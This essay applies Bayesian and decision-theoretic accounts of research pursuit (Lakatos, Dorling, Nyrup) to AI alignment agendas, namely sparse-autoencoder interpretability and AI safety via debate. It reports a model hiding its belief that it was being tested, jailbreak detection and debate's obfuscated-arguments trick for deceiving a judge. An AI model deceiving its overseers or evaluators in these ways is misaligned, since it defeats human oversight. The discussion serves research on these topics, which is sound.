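After a failed prediction, astronomers have to decide whether to go on working with Newton's theory, as well as how far to believe it. Lakatos's rule was about whether to go on working with it. He wrote that the hard core is "'irrefutable' by the methodological decision of its proponents". Dorling's calculation doesn't represent this decision. It shows that credence in the theory can stay at 0.897, but an astronomer with that credence could spend the next ten years looking for flaws in the theory, and one whose credence had dropped to 0.2 could go on using it in every calculation.

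Lakatos himself mostly separated believing a theory from working on it. Nyrup (2017) points out in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* that when Lakatos spoke of accepting a theory, he usually meant testing it and developing it further. Scientists could accept a theory in this sense while knowing it was false, provided some of its new predictions had come true. Rejecting a programme meant deciding to stop working on it. *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003) similarly argues that scientists in general don't just assign probabilities to theories but also build research projects on the ones they favour.

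### Three researchers

A chemist may work for years on a theory she doubts. Jöns Jacob Berzelius did something like this in the early nineteenth century when he measured the atomic weights that John Dalton's atomic theory needed while drawing attention to the theory's many difficulties. On Nyrup's reading, Berzelius did the work to find out whether to accept the theory, not because he already accepted it.

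Other researchers work on a theory to refute it. Followers of René Descartes explained the planets' motions with whirlpools of invisible matter. Lakatos notes that Newton himself developed their theory to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws. *The Duhem Problem* remarks that a scientist who does this is really betting against the theory.

Scientists just as often believe a theory without choosing to work on it. A physicist can be nearly certain of the law of the lever but not want to spend a year on it, because there is little left to find out.

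A scientist may work hard on a theory they think improbable, or neglect one they think probable. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of a high prior in the historical reconstructions. Some Bayesians define a credence by how a person would bet, and *The Duhem Problem* asks what scientists do that could count as placing a bet. Choosing a research topic cannot count, because Newton worked on the vortex theory without supporting it.

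### Choosing work by its expected value

A Bayesian can connect believing a hard core to choosing to work on it by treating research as a choice under uncertainty. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took this approach in the 1870s in what he called the economy of research, asking how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. In choosing a hypothesis to test, he cared more about how easily scientists could refute it if it was false than about "the trifling merit of being likely".

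Nyrup turned Peirce's idea into a decision model. Someone who works on T may end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided, and the value of each outcome depends on whether T is true. Here is a simplified version. Accepting T is worth V if T is true and costs L if T is false, and not accepting it is worth nothing either way. Let a be the chance that an experiment's result supports T if T is true, and b the chance that it does so if T is false. If a researcher does not yet accept T, but would after a supporting result, the expected gain from the experiment is:

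gain = P(T) × a × V − P(not-T) × b × L

If the researcher already accepts T, the experiment can help only by changing their mind:

gain = P(not-T) × (1 − b) × L − P(T) × (1 − a) × V

An experiment has no gain if the researcher would make the same choice whatever the result. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, define the worth of pursuing an idea as its expected value for knowledge minus its expected practical cost.

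In 1980 most doctors thought that excess acid, often due to stress, caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected bacteria, and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause many ulcers. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that they were right to pursue the idea even though the evidence was against it when they started. Drugs based on the acid theory worked reasonably well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach.

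Suppose that a laboratory of the time gave the acid theory a credence of 0.6 and the bacterial theory 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Let V and L both be 10, so that the laboratory accepts any theory it thinks more probable than not. It has time for one of two trials:

- It can give patients antibiotics. Their ulcers stay healed with probability 0.9 if the bacterial theory is true and 0.05 if it is false.
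- It can test another acid-reducing drug. The drug works with probability 0.7 if the acid theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, since such drugs help many patients whatever first caused their ulcers.

If the antibiotics work, the laboratory's credence in the bacterial theory rises from 0.2 to 0.82 and it accepts the theory. The expected gain from the antibiotic trial is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 10, or 1.4. If the acid-reducing drug fails, the laboratory's credence in the acid theory drops from 0.6 to 0.47 and it stops accepting the theory. The expected gain from the drug trial is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.2. The laboratory should therefore work on the bacterial theory, even though it considers that theory a third as probable as the acid theory. If each trial used resources worth 1 on the same scale, only the antibiotic trial would be worth running.

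The difference comes from how informative the trials are. If the laboratory could test the acid theory as sharply as the bacterial one, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the expected gain would be 3.2 and the acid theory would deserve the effort. But the bacterial theory could still be the better choice if its success were worth more. Antibiotics might cure a disease that acid-reducing drugs only control, and if that raised V for the bacterial theory to 30, the expected gain from the antibiotic trial would be 5.0.

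The same formulas explain why a researcher might want to refute a theory. Suppose her colleagues accept T with a credence of 0.8, hers is 0.1, and an experiment as sharp as the antibiotic trial would change their minds if it went against T. The experiment is worth 1.1 by their credence but about 8.5 by hers, because she thinks it will very probably rid them of a mistake. Even a sharp experiment on the law of the lever, however, has no gain, because a physicist with a credence of 0.99 who got an unfavourable result would still be 91 per cent sure of the law and would probably blame the apparatus.

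V and L are the weak point because nobody knows how to measure the value of a discovery in the same units as a salary. Nyrup suggests avoiding the comparison by fixing the budget first, then choosing the set of projects with the highest expected value for knowledge. This is enough for the laboratory, which has to spend its year on something, but not for a government deciding how large the budget should be.

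### Judging promise in advance

Paul Feyerabend doubted that anyone could make such estimates. As Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise*, Feyerabend thought that scientists can find out how a theory will perform only by doing the research they are deciding whether to do. He similarly argued against Lakatos that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to progress for a long time. Lakatos conceded most of this, but replied that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" as long as the players do not deceive themselves about the risk.

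That concession went too far. In a reply that Nyrup reports, Philip Quinn imagined a hunter with an even chance of killing whatever she shoots at. A tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but a wounded tiger is very dangerous, so she should hunt rabbits. Admitting the danger would not make it sensible to hunt tigers. Feyerabend's argument would defeat this reply only if nothing about a programme gave any indication of its prospects, which is hard to believe.

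Philosophers disagree about what the best indications are. Larry Laudan, who popularized the distinction between accepting and pursuing theories in 1977, advised scientists to pursue whichever line of research was currently solving problems fastest. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that the rate of progress also depends on how many people work on a theory. General relativity made little progress between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then had a major revival. Physicists following Laudan's rule would not have pursued it during that period.

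Duerr and Fischer would instead ask whether a theory can be expected to explain a lot, unify different phenomena or stay simple, and let competent judges weigh these virtues. Fleisher emphasises testability, which makes even a false theory worth working on because tests will show that it is false. He considers this an epistemic reason, as evidence is, and not merely a practical one, since it concerns success in finding things out. Others judge the experiment as well as the theory. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, lists the expected gain in knowledge, the likelihood of success and feasibility, which are close to the quantities in the formulas above.

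DiMarco and Khalifa, in *Sins of inquiry* (2022), judge research by whether it breaks norms for asking and answering questions, rather than by a calculation. Duerr and Fischer reply that most projects have some faults and compete with other faulty projects, so somebody has to weigh the faults against the likely benefits. Their reply seems right where money is short, though a grant committee may find a list of norms easier to apply than a set of probabilities.

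Some famous disagreements about theories may also have been disputes about their promise. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues that Copernicus and his opponents disagreed mainly about which approach was more worth pursuing. Copernicus thought further revisions to Ptolemy's system were unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate. His own system was far from complete, so he could hardly have offered it as the better finished theory.

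### Is there a minimum credence?

Some philosophers think that a theory must be reasonably probable to deserve serious work. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that physicists can have other reasons for choosing a theory, such as their job prospects or the fact that somebody has already worked it out. But he thinks that such reasons are convincing only if all the alternatives are about equally promising, and that a strong commitment to a theory requires good reason to trust it. Kitcher (1990) argues that work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. On his view, a scientist should take up a less probable theory only if others in the community are working on the more probable one.

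Nyrup answers Kitcher that a reliable test of a false theory usually produces a truth, namely that the theory is false. He also describes physicists who went on testing a theory after giving it up. In the 1980s some physicists proposed a "fifth force", about 1 per cent as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 experiments had ruled it out, but several groups carried on. They already had the apparatus and could use it to look for other small departures from Newton's law of gravitation and to improve their methods. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues likewise allow that scientists can rationally pursue an idea they know to be false if the work improves a technique or a better model.

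The table gives the gain, calculated from the formulas, for different starting credences when L = 10 and the experiment is as sharp as the antibiotic trial (a = 0.9, b = 0.05).

| Credence in T before the experiment | Gain if V = 10 | Gain if V = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.6 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

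If the starting credence in T is too low, even a favourable result will not persuade anybody to accept T, so the experiment is pointless unless it has side benefits like those of the fifth-force experiments. The minimum credence is about 0.05 when V is 10 and about 0.02 when V is 30, and a sharper experiment would lower it further, so no single minimum applies to all research. There is also a maximum credence, which agrees with Nyrup's remark that testing a theory with no chance of being false is as pointless as testing one with no chance of being true.

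Dawid's claim is more plausible for the theories he has in mind. String theorists have worked for decades without an experiment that could settle whether the theory is right, and much of the value of their work therefore depends on its being true or close to it. Someone who can settle the question with one trial can reasonably start out much more doubtful.

### What becomes of Lakatos's rule

This account explains a good deal of what Lakatos recommended. Researchers cannot derive predictions from T while constantly changing it, so they have to hold it fixed to learn anything from their experiments, whatever their credence in it. They have good reason to check the protective belt first when the auxiliary hypotheses are doubtful and easy to test. The account also explains why Lakatos insisted on new predictions. If researchers change the belt only to accommodate a known failure, they gain no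 new experiment that could change anyone's mind. The programme may then be hardly worth working on, even if the failure barely lowered credence in its hard core.

Lakatos also wanted scientists to shelter young programmes for a while from powerful established rivals. A young programme has had few opportunities to succeed, so credence in it may be low, but it often has many untested predictions. Working on it can therefore have a high expected gain despite the low credence.

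A Bayesian has to drop other parts of the rule. Researchers can decide to use T in their work, but they cannot decide to make it irrefutable, because their credence in it should keep changing as results come in. If that credence drops far enough, the expected gain from working on T will fall below that of some other project, and they should switch. Lakatos judged programmes by their records, but the expected gain depends on future experiments, and a good record matters only as evidence about those.

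He also thought that scientists could stick to a degenerating programme in private, but that journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse to fund them. Nyrup objects that if a scientist has good reason to persist because the programme may recover, a foundation has the same reason to fund the work. On the expected-value account, both have to consider what the next experiment is likely to show and how valuable that would be. The scientist may still judge the work more worthwhile than the foundation does, if the scientist already has the apparatus and skills.

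The account does not replace Lakatos's positive heuristic, the partly worked-out plan for developing a programme. Scientists can use expected values to rank experiments that somebody has proposed, but they need a plan like Newton's to think of those experiments.

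## Applying the calculation to an alignment agenda: sparse autoencoders

An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Agendas resemble Lakatos's programmes because their supporters keep a central claim and replace the methods around it. When experimental results are disappointing, supporters have to decide whether to blame the method or the claim. Dorling, Howson, Urbach and Strevens designed their calculations for cases from the history of science. None of them published an application to alignment, so the one here is an illustration of their method.

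### How an agenda differs from a theory

The core of an alignment agenda usually says that an approach can work, often by some date, such as before AI systems become powerful enough to do great harm. Whether this is true depends partly on what researchers do, whereas the truth of Newton's theory did not depend on what astronomers did. If most researchers leave, the approach is less likely to succeed in time, so anyone stating a credence in T has to assume some amount of effort.

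The date in T matters as well, because without one its supporters can always say that success is still to come. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.5 that an approach will succeed within ten years, spread evenly over those years. After four years without success, the credence should be 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, even if no experiment has gone badly.

The rivals also differ. Hardly any rival to Newton's theory could explain the Moon's acceleration, but the main rival to an agenda is the view that the approach will never work well enough, and anyone who holds that view will expect the agenda's early tools to lose to simpler methods. If A is the claim that the test was fair, a disappointing result is about equally probable on the rivals whether A is true or false. The rival ratio r is therefore about 1, as in a crucial experiment, and the result multiplies the odds on T by the prior probability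 that the test was unfair.

Often, though, the assumption in doubt is that the agenda's first working tool does what its makers hope. Supporters may believe the approach is possible largely because this tool seems to work. T and A are then not independent, and T loses some support if the tool fails.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks to find out how they produce their answers. Many hope to use this knowledge to check whether a model is safe. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage from a founding paper of the field in which Elhage and colleagues compare the work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped that it would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

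A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of a series of layers. Researchers who first tried to work out what each number, or neuron, stands for found that some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

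A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. One half converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero. The other half rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed pattern for each number that is not zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective, which is to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

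‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z)

D holds the fixed patterns, which researchers call features, and b is a constant. The first term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find. After training, another language model reads the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

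If the features matched the concepts the model uses, researchers could use them to interpret its thinking, look for signs of deception, or change its behaviour by turning a feature up or down. But the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction with few features, so an SAE could do well on it and still divide the activations in ways that have little to do with how the model works.

Let T be the claim that researchers can understand language models well enough to support safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such safety claims, for example that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely in Anthropic's models. Let A be the claim that present SAEs find the features that matter. Let E be the 2025 finding that SAEs usually did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

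### The results of 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., January 2025) tested how well different methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. The tests used two versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of publicly released language models, and Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for them. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each layer tested, with 144 generated training examples per concept, which most of the competing methods could use. The measure for detection was the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A low rating on any of these sharply reduced the overall score.

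| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in plain words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as the pattern for the concept. This very simple method beat the SAEs at both tasks. The last row suggests that the labels caused most of the SAEs' poor detection, because using examples to pick the feature nearly closed the gap, though it didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues also partly blamed the labels, which tend to describe particular words instead of more abstract ideas.

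A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations with labelled examples. They compared probes built from 16 or 128 SAE features with five kinds of ordinary probe on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They expected SAEs to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. In those conditions an ordinary probe can easily learn an accidental pattern, and they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to.

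To make the comparison fair, they imagined somebody who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. On average, adding them didn't help in any condition. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and performance went down slightly. As an example of what could go wrong, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

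Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why others had reported better results. When they let SAE probes use a whole text instead of only its last word, the share of datasets on which these probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. When they let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. Eight SAE designs published over about two years showed no statistically significant improvement on the task.

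The third result came in March from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a great deal of effort into SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new examples (AUC above 0.999). Single SAE features could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

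The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. The team looked at which features separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones and noticed that only the harmless set happened to contain questions, a difference the ordinary probe would probably have relied on. They corrected this before running the comparison, which favoured the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in their datasets with SAEs, and were then able to find them with ordinary probes too.

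### Where researchers put the blame

Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations, which illustrate Duhem's problem. Their SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly or missed some of them, in which case better SAEs could still work. The SAEs might have represented accidental patterns just as well as real ones. Or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so that even a perfect SAE would have failed. The team guessed that several of these were true, and said they were much less sure than before that even the best possible SAE should beat an ordinary probe on new data.

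They nevertheless decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", and that their own result alone would not have been enough. They were also influenced by the other negative results, known defects of SAEs, and the rarity of convincing successes, which they argued should have been more common if SAEs were a great step forward.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the probing experiments had tested. He thought they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He expected that even SAEs that broke activations down perfectly into understandable features might not produce better probes. He also thought that when a simple method outside interpretability wins, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than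 they had thought. So his defence of A also counted somewhat against T, or at least against the value of pursuing it.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, gave reasons an ideal SAE might lose. The experiments used the same layer for every task, and the model might not represent the relevant concept there. Some tasks may also need many concepts, and an SAE probe can use only a few. One of the researchers replied that the results don't matter much to someone who only wants to discover unexpected features. But SAEs are much less useful in practice if they find the model's own concepts and these are not the ones people need.

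### The calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher at the start of 2025 gives T a credence of 0.5. If T is true, she thinks there is an even chance that present SAEs find the features that matter (A). If T is false, she gives A only 0.05, because she doubts that such good tools would exist if nobody could understand models well enough. Her overall credence in A is therefore 0.275.

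If A is true, E is improbable but possible, since good SAEs might still do worse in some fair comparisons, so she gives it a probability of 0.1. If A is false, she expects E, with a probability of 0.8 if T is true and 0.9 if T is also false.

| Possibility | Prior | Probability of E | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| T true, A false | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.305 |
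| T false, A true | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.004 |
| T false, A false | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.4275 | 0.653 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.655 | 1 |

Her credence in T drops from 0.5 to about 0.34, and her credence in A from 0.275 to about 0.04. The evidence counts mostly against the SAEs, but it lowers her credence in T much more than credence in Newton's theory fell in 1853.

Most of the fall in her credence in T comes from the link between T and A, as in the case of the instrument that scientists trusted partly because of T. If she had given A the same credence of 0.275 whether T was true or false, her credence in T would have fallen only to 0.47. Dorling's short formula, which assumes independence, would put it at about 0.49, because r is only about 0.1. Overall, E has a probability of 0.86 if T is false and 0.45 if it is true.

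She counts the three 2025 results as one failure. If she treated each as a separate failure with its own auxiliary assumption, she would multiply the odds on T by 0.52 three times and end with a credence of 0.13. That would be a mistake, because all three groups tested Gemma Scope SAEs, mostly on the same family of models. If those SAEs are poor, one false assumption would explain all three results.

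Supporters and critics of interpretability can agree on all of this and still disagree about the inputs. The table varies one or two inputs at a time and holds the rest fixed.

| Change to the example | T after E | A after E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| SAEs were one route among many (A has 0.2 if T is true) | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| SAEs were nearly the only route (A has 0.8 if T is true) | 0.22 | 0.08 |
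| Good SAEs would often lose such tests (E has 0.5 if A is true) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| One route among many, and good SAEs would often lose | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| The researcher starts with 0.8 in T | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| The researcher starts with 0.2 in T | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A defender who holds the view in the fifth row loses very little confidence. Marks's argument about probes supports one half of that view. He also seems to have held something like the other half, since he had thought for some time that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Someone who thought this would not have relied much on SAEs being a complete dictionary, but Marks accepted that many others had, and that they "probably do have a big update to make".

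These others cannot escape by deciding afterwards that SAEs were only ever one route among many, because the calculation must use the credence in A given T that they held before the results. What they wrote and funded at the time is some evidence of that credence. Smith and colleagues thought that the field's large investment had made most sense if SAEs could transform everything else in interpretability.

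If the SAEs had won, the same researcher's credence in T would have risen from 0.5 to 0.80. A supporter who would have treated that result as strong evidence for the agenda can't consistently treat the failure as no evidence. The defender in the fifth row avoids this inconsistency only by accepting that success would have raised their credence in T less, to about 0.68.

The disagreement over how often good SAEs would lose is easier to settle, because researchers can test it without taking a view on T. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest trying probes on small models trained to play board games, where researchers already know the true features. If probes built from those features also lost to ordinary ones, Marks would be right about the test. Mayo recommends this kind of separate check on an auxiliary.

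### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Some later work has tested A directly by running SAEs on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of these features. The figure depends heavily on the set-up, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, describe another artificial test in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. These results show that SAEs can miss most of the features even when the features exist, but they can't show how many SAEs miss in a real language model, where nobody knows the true features.

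Other results are more favourable. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to the AxBench steering test and used labelled examples both to choose the features and to label them. Their SAEs scored close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model with little compute. This improvement supports the view that poor labels were partly to blame for the 2025 results, though LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original test, well behind prompting at 0.894. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) answered a different criticism, that an SAE's features change arbitrarily with its size. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large models and found that the larger ones kept many of the smaller ones' features, as their theory had predicted. This makes it more likely that there is a definite set of features to find, but does not show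 whether those features are useful.

Lamsiyah and colleagues think that many of the apparent contradictions come from studies of different questions. An SAE may recover the features of an artificial dataset, produce features that people can describe, identify what the model actually computes, or help with a practical task, and success at one does not imply success at another. For example, showing that a feature can steer a model does not show that the model normally uses that feature. By this standard, A as stated above combines several claims. The 2025 results mainly concern practical usefulness, and a defender of SAEs can fairly say that they were weaker evidence about the other claims.

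Meanwhile, several researchers have kept something like T and replaced A. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Kantamneni had led the probing study the year before. One language model writes the description, another tries to rebuild the activation from it, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Anthropic used the tool while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, the team checked its main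 findings with independent methods.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have questioned the reason for using SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. He says the old image model's last layer looked incomprehensible because of ordinary design faults. He reports that once these are fixed, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models usually have roles that people can describe briefly and use to predict when the neurons will fire. If this is right, A was false for a reason that supports T.

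Neurons still produce the kind of result that hurt SAEs, though. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did better at steering models, where they performed about as well as trained methods, and at helping an auditor find hidden behaviour.

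### A more modest core

The two best-known interpretability teams have also changed what they are trying to show. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others, announced that DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a model that could tell when it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

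*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year its team has turned to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey argues mostly that this work is needed. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more, and developers have had to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. A decision about what to work on does not by itself show that anyone at Anthropic has lost confidence in the older goal.

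Lowering the goal changes T, just as chemists changed Prout's hypothesis when they stopped insisting on whole-number weights. Suppose that, of the researcher's original 0.5 credence in not-T, 0.3 goes to the claim that researchers can achieve only partial understanding, enough to catch some problems but not to support strong safety claims. The other 0.2 goes to the claim that interpretability will not help much. Suppose also that the disappointing results of 2025 have a probability of 0.86 under either claim. Successes like the Opus 4.6 audit have a probability of 0.6 if researchers can achieve full or partial understanding, and 0.1 if they can achieve neither.

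| | Before 2025 | After the disappointing results | After successful audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding good enough for safety claims (T) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Only partial understanding | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The modest claim, that interpretability will help at least somewhat, is true in the first two rows. Its credence falls only from 0.80 to 0.74 after the 2025 results and then rises to 0.94. T ends at 0.44, still below where it began, because a successful audit is no more probable given full understanding than given partial understanding.

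A defender might reply that audits would succeed more often if full understanding were achievable. If success were twice as probable on T as on partial understanding, 0.6 against 0.3, the final probability of T would be 0.59, higher than its initial probability. That ratio seems optimistic for audits in which researchers explained particular episodes and had to confirm their findings by other methods. It would be more reasonable if interpretability alone had let them rule out a kind of misbehaviour, since a partial understanding could hardly do that.

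## Credence across several alignment agendas

A fall in credence in interpretability does not have to raise credence in any other alignment agenda. Rival theories of gravity contradict one another, so a person's credences in them can add up to at most 1. Alignment agendas seldom contradict one another. Interpretability and better methods of supervision could both succeed, and all the agendas could fail, so a person can consistently give each of three agendas a credence of 0.5 or give each 0.05.

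A setback E for one agenda raises the credence in another, Y, only if the setback was more probable given that Y will succeed:

P(Y | E) > P(Y) exactly when P(E | Y) > P(E | not-Y)

Sparse autoencoders' losses to simple probes in 2025 probably supported using such probes to monitor models, since those losses were more likely if probes work well. They were no reason to be more confident in agendas unrelated to probes. When two agendas depend on the same assumption, a setback for one should usually lower credence in both.

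### AI safety via debate

AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person or a weaker AI model decides who won, and developers train both systems to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to software. One system writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, the first system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the code uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

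The 2018 proposal included a proof that debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle much harder problems than the judge could alone, if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Let T be the claim that debate can train capable AI systems to give true answers to questions their judges could not settle alone. Let A be the claim that a particular set of rules is enough to achieve this. The main rival to T is the view that debate rewards the more persuasive side.

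*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions. The dishonest side had several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to block them. A debater could steer the discussion away from weak points, so the team made both sides state separate claims and continue the debate on a single disputed one. A debater could also make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited, so the team let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, which would not know how the debate had continued.

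Then the team found a trick it could not block, which it called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without either side knowing where the mistake is. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. Eventually the argument rests on many plausible claims, some of them false.

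The honest debater can only reply that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument of the same length, so the judge cannot easily tell the two cases apart. If 1 step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 10 steps at random finds the mistake only 1 time in 100.

The simplest example in *Debate update* is a number too large for anyone to factor, although a quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

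### Were the rescues progressive?

The early changes to the rules had little effect on credence in T. Almost any first set of rules has loopholes, so the loopholes were about as probable if T was true as if it was false. The changes did little to raise credence either, because they blocked tricks the team already knew about. Obfuscated arguments lowered it more, because the team seemed able to build one for every physics question it was studying. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose every step people can understand, however long the argument was. They now thought that debate could verify only arguments short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

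The prover–estimator protocol of 2025 was a bigger change. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle. A prover whose argument hides a mistake it cannot locate cannot tell which estimates are wrong, so it does no better than chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning in this way without much more computing power than the prover has.

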